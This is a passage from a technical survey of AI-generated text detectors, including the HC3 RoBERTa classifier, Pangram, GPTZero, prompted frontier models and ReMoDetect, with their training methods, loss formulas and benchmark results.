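where y is 1 for a ChatGPT answer and 0 for a human one. It then shifts w, b and all of RoBERTa's own parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that p is 0.9. If ChatGPT did write the answer, the loss is 0.11, and if a person wrote it, the loss is 2.30. The size of the correction to z is the gap between p and y, so 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A classifier therefore learns mostly from the examples it gets wrong, and Pangram's developers later built their whole procedure around this.

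One training pass through the English answers was enough. For Chinese, Guo and colleagues used a Chinese version of RoBERTa and made two passes. For comparison, they also built a simpler detector that uses GPT-2 small to count how many of a text's tokens fall among the model's 10 most probable choices, the top 100, the top 1,000 or beyond. It then applies the same formula for p, with these four counts in place of h, so it combines the probability-based and trained approaches.

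The tests varied the length of the text. The table gives the F1 score on unseen English answers and on single sentences cut from them.

| Detector | Trained on | F1, full answers | F1, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | full answers | 99.8% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa | single sentences | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Rank counts | full answers | 98.3% | 71.6% |
| Rank counts | single sentences | 86.3% | 88.2% |

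RoBERTa trained on single sentences worked well on both sentences and full answers, while RoBERTa trained on full answers did much worse on sentences. Guo and colleagues also deleted every sentence containing a giveaway, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's answers or "Hmm" and "Nope" in human ones. The F1 on full answers hardly changed, but the detector trained on the cleaned answers scored 87.2% on single sentences, up from 81.9%, so the original detector had probably relied on the giveaways to some extent.

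### Habits of ChatGPT and quirks of HC3

The F1 of 99.8% is less impressive than it looks because the test answers came from the same chatbot and the same five sources as the training answers. Some of the differences between the human and ChatGPT answers in HC3 are specific to ChatGPT in the weeks after its launch. It used a smaller vocabulary than people did, expressed less negative emotion and often linked its points with phrases such as "on the other hand". A classifier can learn these differences, but much of what it learns may be useless for detecting a model that writes differently.

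Other differences have little to do with machine writing. In HC3's general-knowledge questions, human answers average 35 words and ChatGPT's 132, and in medicine the averages are 93 and 210, so a classifier could separate many of the answers by length alone. It could also use formatting. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, the technical report on the detector of that name, show an example from HC3 Plus, an extended version of the collection. The human answer has a stray space before every comma and full stop, and an emoji at the end. The ChatGPT answer has neither, and in one place it lacks the space after a full stop. A classifier trained on such pairs could score very well by checking the spacing.

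Most of HC3's English part comes from one Reddit forum, which still supplied 69% of the pairs after *Detecting the Machine* (2026) removed duplicate questions. Guo and colleagues had added "Explain like I'm five" to ChatGPT's prompt for the forum's questions, so its answers are in a style that few students or reviewers would ask for.

Guo and colleagues took the modest losses between their test sets as evidence that the RoBERTa detector handles unfamiliar data, but those sets all came from HC3 and differed only in text length and in the giveaways. Three years later, Adam and colleagues ran the detector on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts in each of five domains. At 1% FPR it detected 6.1% of the machine-written scientific abstracts and none of the machine-written stories, essays, paper reviews or product reviews. Its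 AUROC on essays was 0.26, so in about three of every four pairs it rated the human essay as more like ChatGPT than the machine one.

Both the source models and the domains changed between HC3 and this test, so the result does not show which change hurt performance more. The company that ran the test also sells a competing product, but a biased choice of texts alone seems unlikely to explain zeros in four of the five domains. The training data cannot be the whole explanation either, because ReMoDetect's reward model was trained on the same collection and ReMoDetect does not fail this way on later models.

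### Pangram: matched texts and repeated retraining

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an attempt to remove such shortcuts. Emi and Spero founded Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. They used only human texts from 2021 or earlier, to avoid mislabeling machine text as human. Of the 28 million texts, 15 million are business and product reviews, 7 million are books and 3 million are scientific papers. Only 23,000 are student writing, although checking student work is the use of detectors that gets the most public attention.

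Emi and Spero's first technique, *mirror prompts*, has a language model write a counterpart to each human text, matched in subject and length. For a four-star restaurant review, they prompt the model for a four-star review of the same restaurant with about the same number of words. For a student essay, they first ask a model for a good title and then for an essay of the same length under that title. Sometimes the prompt also includes the opening sentences of the original, which pulls the model towards the human author's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. They tuned the prompts by hand for each domain and filtered out openings such as "Sure, here is an essay". Because the pairs match in subject, length and format, the classifier is left to learn mostly how models write.

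Their second device deals with the arithmetic of the loss. When Emi and Spero trained on random samples of growing size, the accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per domain and never got above 98%, even with a million examples in total. Their explanation is that most texts are easy. Once p is 0.999 for a machine text, the correction is 0.001, and another million texts like it teach the classifier next to nothing. Writing mirrors for 28 million documents would also have cost far too much. So they looked for the difficult texts, in a procedure they call *hard negative mining*:

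1. Train a first classifier on 40,000 examples per domain, human texts and mirrors together.
2. Run it over the whole pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags.
3. Sample up to 10,000 of these from each domain and have language models write a mirror for each.
4. Add both to the training set, train again, and repeat until the new classifier is no better than the last.

Pangram's developers kept about four million human documents out of the hard negative mining to measure its effect. The false positive rate on these documents, weighted by domain, fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

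| Domain | FPR before mining | FPR after mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| English learners' writing | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |

Student writing improved although there were too few essays to mine, which suggests that corrections in one domain help in others. Email is a better test, because Emi and Spero kept it out of training entirely. They used the public Enron archive. Their table shows the FPR on email falling from 6.6% to zero. Elsewhere in the report, however, they give 0.8% for the classifier that had never seen email, and zero errors on 1,000 messages after they trained it on the rest of the archive. The 0.8% is probably the fair figure for an unfamiliar domain. It is still low, though it is 40 times the average over familiar domains.

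Earlier commercial detectors had often mistaken English learners' writing for AI text. On such writing, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 91 English-test essays, none of 3,907 school essays and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. Its training pool included 165,000 texts by English learners.

Emi and Spero also tested Pangram on source models missing from its training data. At 1% FPR, it caught between 99.6% and 100% of the texts from seven open models, including Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat. This is far better than the ChatGPT detector's result, but the test was easier. Some of the seven, such as Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Pangram had been trained extensively on ChatGPT's output. The machine texts in the company's main benchmark also came from the same sort of prompt as the training mirrors (ask for a title, then for an essay with that title),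 so the benchmark did not cover the many other ways people use a chatbot. Emi and Spero predicted that Pangram would keep working as models became more capable, but it has since missed texts from a newly released model.

The mining originally covered only human texts. For a shared competition based on RAID, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) applied it to machine texts in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*. They put the machine texts on which the classifier was most wrong back into the training set with their human counterparts, then retrained. Later versions also handle mixed authorship. Pangram 3.1, released in January 2026 and described by Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) in *Pangram 3.1*, follows the first version that could classify text in which human and machine wording are blended throughout. For training, the developers measure how much a language model changed a human text by the distance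 between the edited text and the original.

### GPTZero's categories and its comparison with rivals

GPTZero began as a detector based on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text. It is now a trained classifier too, with a training set that includes 16 million news articles, 8 million web articles and 2.8 million encyclopedia entries. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that GPTZero, like Pangram, learned from human texts and machine-written mirrors of them. Adam and colleagues describe a different way of finding difficult cases, in which users can dispute a verdict and the company groups the disputed documents by type to see where it needs more data.

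GPTZero's main design choice is to add a "mixed" class to "human" and "AI". A 50% score from a two-class classifier is ambiguous, because it can mean that half of the text is machine-written or that there is an even chance that all of it is. The "mixed" class covers the first case. GPTZero also scores each sentence, and its training minimises the sum of a document loss and a weighted sentence loss. The "AI" class has three subclasses: text that a model wrote outright, AI text that a model reworded, and human text that a model polished. A person's own draft therefore counts as AI once a model has polished it. Of 4,631 such drafts, GPTZero classified 90% as polished, 247 as plain AI and 205 as human.

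Adam and colleagues ran their main comparison on the same five sets of texts on which the ChatGPT detector failed. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use thresholds set at a 1% false positive rate, while the three commercial products, including the paid service Originality, use their own thresholds.

| Detector | Abstracts | Stories | Essays | Paper reviews | Product reviews |
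|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4.4% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 22.4% | 41.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Originality | 95.1% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 94.9% | 82.6% |
| Pangram 3.1 | 87.2% | 96.0% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| GPTZero | 99.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

The most important result here is the gap between the probability-based detectors and the commercial classifiers. Adam and colleagues attribute it to the age of the scoring models, which no longer resemble the source models closely enough. They ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models instead of its usual Falcon pair, which may have lowered its score somewhat, but hardly by 90 points.

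GPTZero's lead over Pangram is much less certain. The accuracy and detection rates imply that Pangram flagged essentially no human texts in four of the domains and about two in a thousand essays, while GPTZero flagged about four in a thousand abstracts. Pangram was therefore running at a stricter threshold on abstracts, the domain where it trailed GPTZero most, so some of the gap comes from a choice about how many false accusations to accept. The AUROC on abstracts, 0.93 for Pangram and 0.999 for GPTZero, suggests that the threshold explains only part of the gap.

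A second comparison used 1,000 texts processed by paraphrasing tools or by services that promise to get AI text past detectors. GPTZero detected 93.5% of them and Pangram 49.7%. However, the company trains GPTZero on output from such services, and its report refers to the same list of services for both training and testing. Pangram may not have been trained on output from some of them.

GPTZero and Pangram agree fairly well on texts that neither company chose. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. The verdicts matched for 88.2%. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that only Pangram flagged. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so Pangram may have caught more AI text or wrongly flagged more human text. The study used version 2 of Pangram, and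 both products have changed since. GPTZero complains on its website that academic papers often treat detectors as unchanging and don't name the version they tested, which it says makes many comparisons meaningless. The complaint is fair, and it also means that a good result for one version doesn't show that the next is as accurate.

### Open Pangram, RoBERTa and Binoculars on web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who had no product to sell, compared the families in October 2026 to choose detectors for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026. They tested two open classifiers from Pangram's research on edited text. One is a large RoBERTa with 355 million parameters, and the other, the open Pangram model, is a three-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama 3.2. Both were trained on human texts and on versions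 written or edited by newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so this RoBERTa had far better training data than the ChatGPT detector. They also tested Binoculars with its Falcon pair, Binoculars with a pair of Qwen2.5 models, and the commercial Pangram 4. They set the open detectors' thresholds at 1% FPR on human texts, with one threshold for English and one for all other languages.

On RAID's English texts, mostly written by models from 2023 or earlier, Open Pangram had no advantage at that threshold. It caught 72.0% of the machine texts, and Binoculars caught 72.7%. But Open Pangram ranked the texts better overall, with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.87 for the next best open detector.

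Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of texts that people had written together with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. The texts came from the benchmark of Dycke and colleagues, who had 99 people write essays in an editor that logged every keystroke, prompt and accepted suggestion. The models had typically produced 77% of the tokens. A few human sentences are apparently enough to move Binoculars' average back into the human range, whereas open Pangram was trained on plenty of edited text.

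Every detector did worse outside English. The non-English machine texts again came from models of 2023.

| Detector | Kind | Non-English machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | commercial classifier | 70.8% |
| Open Pangram | classifier on Llama 3.2 | 36.3% |
| Binoculars, Qwen2.5 pair | probability-based | 27.6% |
| Binoculars, Falcon pair | probability-based | 15.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | classifier | 0.5% |

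RoBERTa-large was pretrained almost entirely on English text, and training on labelled examples did not make up for that. Pangram 4 used its own threshold, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but it shows that the texts were detectable.

Visokay and colleagues noticed that a familiar test set can inflate a detector's results. Open Pangram was nearly perfect on a test set made in the same way as its training texts. Its pooled detection rate for fully machine-written English was 89.9% with that set included and 72.5% without it.

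The 1% FPR did not hold on real web pages either. Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written, so nearly every flag must be an error. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered within particular websites, so the classifier was probably reacting to page templates more than to prose. The team also ran Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 of these pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged.

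The families of detectors make different mistakes, so combining two weak detectors can produce a stronger one. Across 1.77 million old English pages, open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, almost exactly the number expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both flags would lower the FPR to about 0.3% but miss more machine text, since a page would escape if either detector passed it. The errors of the two Pangram models are much less independent. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open model had missed and only 4% of those it had caught. Overall, Pangram 4 detected roughly 87% of the machine texts. Some of its misses may come from RAID's base models, whose text may be harder to detect for classifiers trained largely on chatbots. Adam and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in GPTZero for old models such as GPT-2.

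### Peer reviews that a model wrote or polished

Conferences often forbid reviewers to have a model write a review but let them use one to polish their own. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell generated reviews from polished ones. They began with 3,499 reviews from conferences held between 2013 and 2017. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, review the same papers from scratch, expand a few points taken from a human review, or polish a human review while preserving its meaning. The collection has about 50,000 reviews.

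The commercial classifiers did very well on the clear cases. Pangram identified 98.3% of the reviews that a model had written from scratch, and GPTZero identified 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%, though these old reviews are public and may have been in both companies' training data. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the open, probability-based detectors, caught about 70% of the model-written reviews when its threshold was set to flag no human reviews in a calibration set.

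The detectors had trouble with human-written reviews that had been polished with AI. Pangram classed 3.1% of them as "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, where "mixed" would have been defensible. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 4.6%. Ordinary grammar-checker edits were not a problem. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so if every reviewer had polished their text as the rules of many conferences allow, a 3% error rate would have meant some 2,250 false accusations. The study also found false flags on reviews drafted in another language and translated into English by a chatbot. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation of Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

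When Saha and colleagues uploaded the paper along with the reviewer's draft, or left out the instruction to preserve the content, the models tended to add points of their own, and the detectors classed the results as AI significantly more often. Those classifications were arguably correct, since the models had added content.

Two attempts to tailor detection to peer review helped little. The first gave the scoring model the paper under review as context before it computed the review's perplexity. The paper supplies much of the missing prompt, whose absence causes the capybara problem. With this context, the probability-based detectors caught more machine-written reviews but also flagged more legitimate ones. The second attempt was to train new classifiers on reviews alone, using measures of style or numerical summaries of the text. These classifiers failed on reviews by models outside their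 training data, much as the ChatGPT detector had.

The error rates apply to short texts. Pangram divides a document into windows, and a review of about 350 words mostly fits into one, while a full paper fills many. In its 2026 screening, NeurIPS looked at the share of a paper's windows that Pangram flagged, with a limit of 50% in the strictest case. If a polished paper has ten windows, each with an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that more than half of them are flagged is about one in seven million. But a writer whose style triggers the detector in one window may well trigger it in the next, and Saha and colleagues warn that their data do not show how strong that effect is.

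### Asking a frontier model

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* was accused of publishing a prize-winning story written by AI. Many people mocked it for asking the chatbot Claude whether this was true. Earlier research gave them some support, since it had found that chatbots asked whether a text is AI-written lean towards one answer and do worse than trained detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), posted in December, found that this is no longer true of *frontier models*, the most capable ones available.

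Their method needs no training and no access to token probabilities. They give the model one document and a fixed prompt, without web search or examples. The prompt asks separately who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model must list what it noticed, with a quotation for each point, and weigh the evidence before it estimates the share of the prose that came from AI, from 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 or more counts as AI. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the source of the ideas correctly over 10 points more often when it had to list its observations first.

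Desai and colleagues ran ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, reviews and academic writing. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that were certainly human, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The researchers acknowledge that errors this rare cannot rank the two. Even zero errors in a sample of that size is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.03%. The researchers had also removed suspect material from the human set, including machine-translated web spam and everything not in English. Visokay's team had seen open Pangram make errors on both kinds of text.

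Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs co-wrote the study, as did a researcher at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Emi has an interest in Pangram looking good, but the main result, that a general-purpose model can match Pangram, does not obviously serve that interest.

Language models have quickly become better at judging prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy at judging both prose and ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached only 83% on prose.

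Prompting can also be cheaper. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. Not every frontier model is cheaper, though. Desai and colleagues found Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate on the sample, too expensive to run on the full collection.

Detection is still weakest on AI-rewritten text. The table shows the share of the 860 sampled documents whose prose each detector judged correctly. ProseLens is another trained classifier.

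| Detector | Fully human | Fully machine-written | AI-rewritten human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| ProseLens | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |

The detectors' poor results on human text edited by a model are partly due to the labels. The study counts a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In the lightest version of one collection, the edits changed a median of 2% of the words, so missing those texts is hardly a failure. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this group. Its good overall figures therefore leave out the kind of text on which the other detectors did worst.

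Most of the 24 collections are public, so the models may have been trained on some of the documents. To check whether this mattered, Desai and colleagues collected 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy on these was at most 3.4 points lower than on the fiction in the main test. On 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study, the frontier models' labels matched Pangram's for 93% to 98%. The frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labeled human, and there is no independent record of who wrote the flagged articles.

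The written explanations revealed a weakness that scores alone would have hidden. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that the text must predate language models because of a date mentioned in it. This reasoning fails when a model has since reworded an old human text, and Opus's accuracy on such texts fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it relied on the date. Desai and colleagues then replaced every year with 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four of Opus's 190 verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice, so Opus may cite dates more often to justify a verdict than to reach it.

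## ReMoDetect: a reward model turned into a detector

A detector trained on HC3 can work on other kinds of text, although the ChatGPT detector did not. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) used about 2,200 questions from HC3 to train a detector that could tell human stories from stories by Claude 3 Opus, although its training had included neither that model nor that domain. One large difference is the starting model. Guo and colleagues built the ChatGPT detector from RoBERTa, which had learned to fill in blanked-out words, while ReMoDetect starts with a reward model, which had learned to score answers by how much people would prefer them.

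### How a reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers collect two answers to each prompt, written by people or by a language model, and ask human raters which one they prefer, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Some projects also let raters declare a tie. Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers use an existing language model to compare the answers instead, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers at length.

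The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y), which can be positive or negative. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / ( exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l)) )

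Here y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the one that lost. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y_w)) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). This is the S-shaped formula that the ChatGPT detector uses to turn its score into a probability. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

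L_RM(x, y_w, y_l) = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) )

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same result.

| Gap between the scores | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rater's choice | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Loss | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones until the gaps between them are large. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard method.

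The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how an answer about nuclear fusion should score compared with a poem. This is a problem for a detector, which has to apply a single threshold to texts on every subject, but not for training a chatbot, where the reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt.

Lee and colleagues' main experiments start from OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, which has 435 million parameters and is small by current standards. Its score is a rough measure of what people prefer. On unseen pairs from three comparison datasets, it picked the preferred answer 62%, 69% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 99.9% on a fourth, synthetic dataset, but OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern in that data reveals the better answer.

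### Why machine text scores higher

When Lee and colleagues ran this reward model unmodified on news articles, those by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Claude scored higher than human ones from Reuters. Three other reward models, two built on Google's Gemma and one on Llama 3 8B, also scored machine-written stories higher than human ones. The gap in scores was wide for essays and stories and narrower for answers to biomedical questions. The researchers suspect this is because companies do more alignment training on everyday writing than on expert material.

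The ReMoDetect paper argues that alignment training optimises a model to produce text with a high reward, until its text scores higher than ordinary human writing, which is not optimised for reward. The paper compares this to a Go program that trains only to win and ends up beating the best human players.

However, Lee and colleagues note in the slides for the paper that reward models learn from machine-written answers, not human-written ones. Human news or fiction may therefore score low because it differs from the training data, not because people would like it less. The slides also offer two guesses of their own: language models learn from text and labels that other models produced, and people write in individual ways while models are optimised towards an average.

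The unmodified reward model is a weaker detector than its results on GPT-4's stories suggest. Its AUROC on those stories was 0.928, compared with 0.855 for log-likelihood and 0.961 for Fast-DetectGPT, but stories were its best domain. Its average over GPT-4's stories, news and biomedical answers was only 0.790, which implies about 0.72 on the other two domains, while log-likelihood averaged 0.821. The reward model also did worse than log-likelihood on Llama 3 70B (0.809 against 0.935) and Gemini Pro (0.641 against 0.792). Without the labelled training, it would not have been a competitive detector.

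### Training on human and ChatGPT answers

Lee and colleagues start with a reward model already trained on preferences and train it further on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers from HC3, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They always label ChatGPT's answer as the winner, whatever a rater would have thought of it. After this training, the score measures whether a text is more like ChatGPT's writing or a human's, and no longer measures preference.

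A detector trained this way could easily learn the quirks of one chatbot. To limit that, training also uses a *replay buffer*, a set of examples from the reward model's original training data. At each step the model scores some of these examples, and the loss penalizes any difference from the original reward model's scores, with a weight λ of 0.01. DetectAnyLLM improved on ImBD by dropping a similar penalty. ReMoDetect's penalty helped a good deal, but it preserves something different, the reward model's original scores.

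The third ingredient is partly reworded text. Llama 3 70B rewrote a random half of the sentences in each human answer. The result, which Lee and colleagues call *mixed text*, should rank below ChatGPT's answer and above the human original. The Bradley-Terry formula compares only two texts at a time, so the ranking becomes three comparisons. With y_M for the machine answer, y_X for the mixed text and y_H for the human answer, the combined loss is

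L = L_RM(x, y_M, y_H) + λ · d( r(x_b, y_b), r₀(x_b, y_b) ) + β₁ · L_RM(x, y_X, y_H) + β₂ · L_RM(x, y_M, y_X)

where r is the current model, r₀ the original reward model, (x_b, y_b) an old example and d the distance between the two scores. Both β₁ and β₂ are 0.3.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the human answer scores −1 and the machine answer scores 2, ignoring the penalty. If the mixed text also scores −1, the loss is 0.049 + 0.3 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 0.049 = 0.27. If it scores 0.5, halfway between the two, the loss is 0.049 + 0.3 × 0.201 + 0.3 × 0.201 = 0.17, the minimum for these two end scores. The last two terms therefore push the mixed text's score towards the midpoint during training. This probably discourages the model from relying on a single giveaway, such as a stock opening phrase, because the score has to rise with the share of machine wording.

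The procedure takes one pass through the data. Afterwards, GPT-4 Turbo's essays bunched at high scores, while the scores of human essays spread out more than before. Lee and colleagues conjecture that this happens because people have varied backgrounds, while companies train their models in similar ways.

### What the detector reads at test time

Every formula in the paper contains the prompt x, and OpenAssistant's reward model takes a question along with an answer, but the detector does not need the question. In the usage example on the model's download page, Lee and colleagues pass in the text alone. Teachers and editors rarely have the prompt, so the detector must work without it. As a result, it cannot measure whether the text does what someone asked for, and its score can only reflect general qualities of the writing. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) argues that the missing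 prompt weakens zero-shot detectors too, and describes a method for compensating for it.

The example also cuts the text at 512 tokens, a little under 400 English words, so it scores only the opening of a longer document unless the user splits the document into pieces. An essay with a human-written first page could therefore pass as human even if a model wrote the rest.

The code of the online demo for *ReMoDetect* sets the threshold at a raw score of 3.0. It then displays an "AI likelihood" equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−2(score − 3))). The paper prints four sample texts with their scores, and this formula would turn them into the following percentages:

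| Text | Raw score | Percentage in the demo |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a person | −6.01 | 0% |
| Story by GPT-4 Turbo, same opening | 4.91 | 98% |
| News article by a person | −1.70 | 0% |
| News article by Claude 3 Opus, nearly the same opening | 4.04 | 89% |

ReMoDetect classifies all four texts correctly. The percentages are a fixed rescaling of the score, so "89%" does not mean that 89 out of 100 texts with this score are machine-written. The two human texts also score more than four points apart, a reminder that scores depend on the kind of text.

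In these samples the detector receives a little of the prompt, because the machine texts continue the openings of the human ones. The stories even begin with the writing prompt. The human and machine versions share this text, so it does little to distinguish them, but a text from a real user would usually come without it.

### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Lee and colleagues ran their tests on two collections of texts. The first extends the texts used to test Fast-DetectGPT and covers biomedical answers, news and stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The second, MGTBench, covers student essays, Reuters news and stories by five models. The table gives the average AUROC on each collection.

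| Detector | Fast-DetectGPT collection | MGTBench |
|---|---|---|
| ReMoDetect | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.919 | 0.949 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.886 | 0.952 |
| DetectGPT | 0.792 | 0.581 |
| ChatGPT detector | 0.286 | 0.697 |

ReMoDetect was also faster because it passes each text only once through one small model. It took 8.7 seconds on 300 news texts, compared with 63 seconds for Fast-DetectGPT and more than two hours for DetectGPT.

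ReMoDetect's lead over Fast-DetectGPT comes partly from the older models that Fast-DetectGPT used. Fast-DetectGPT ran with its usual two models, both from 2021, and the other probability-based detectors also used GPT-Neo, which works poorly on text from newer models. On DetectRL, Liu and colleagues raised the average score of plain log-likelihood from 66% to 77% just by replacing the base version of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with the instruction-trained version. The comparison also leaves out Binoculars, which uses a newer pair of models by default.

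ReMoDetect has a larger lead at a strict threshold, but also a weakness. These figures are the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

| Domain | ReMoDetect | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical answers | 65.8% | 28.8% |
| News | 93.2% | 64.5% |
| Stories | 93.5% | 72.1% |

On biomedical answers, ReMoDetect had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 but missed about a third of the machine-written texts. This is consistent with the narrower reward gap the researchers had seen in that domain before any training.

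As in the original Fast-DetectGPT tests, each domain has only 150 human texts, so one or two unusual texts set the threshold. If a threshold lets through one human text in 150, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 4%. A detector that scores 70% at "1% FPR" in this test may therefore flag several times more than 1% of human texts in use. MGTBench has 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts per domain, which makes its results more reliable, but the paper gives only AUROC for it.

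ReMoDetect would average 0.985 on the first collection without Gemini Pro. On Gemini Pro's texts it averaged 0.824, not far ahead of Fast-DetectGPT's 0.799. The paper's tables disagree on whether news or stories were harder. One gives 0.745 on news and 0.864 on stories, and another gives 0.882 on news and 0.716 on stories. The averages are almost the same, so the authors may have swapped two rows or mixed two training runs. ReMoDetect was nearly perfect on Gemini Pro's texts in MGTBench, and log-likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT also did much better there. The weakness therefore probably comes more from how the first collection's Gemini Pro texts were produced than from any lasting feature of Gemini's style.

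The comparison with GPTZero, on the same collection, gave these averages:

| Source model | ReMoDetect | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.987 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4 | 0.979 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.986 | 0.957 |

Most of the difference between ReMoDetect and GPTZero comes from biomedical answers, where GPTZero scored between 0.83 and 0.90, and from GPT-4's stories, where it scored 0.826. The two were nearly even on news, except that GPTZero did better on text from Gemini Pro. Matching a commercial product was an impressive result in 2024 for a free model trained on a few thousand answers. The comparison doesn't apply to the current GPTZero, which the company has since retrained many times on far more data.

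### Where the improvement comes from

Lee and colleagues added ReMoDetect's components one at a time and tested each version on the GPT-4 texts from the Fast-DetectGPT collection to find out which component accounts for its performance.

| Version | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model as OpenAssistant released it | 0.790 | 16.7% |
| Trained on HC3 pairs | 0.905 | 38.9% |
| With the replay buffer | 0.955 | 59.3% |
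| With mixed texts (the full ReMoDetect) | 0.979 | 77.0% |

The gains in AUROC shrink from row to row, but the gains in detection rate shrink only slightly, from 22 to 20 to 18 points. Although the mixed texts add little AUROC, they raise the detection rate at a strict threshold almost as much as the replay buffer does. Fast-DetectGPT has an AUROC of 0.906 and an average detection rate of 31.6% on the same texts, about the same as the version trained on HC3 pairs without any safeguard.

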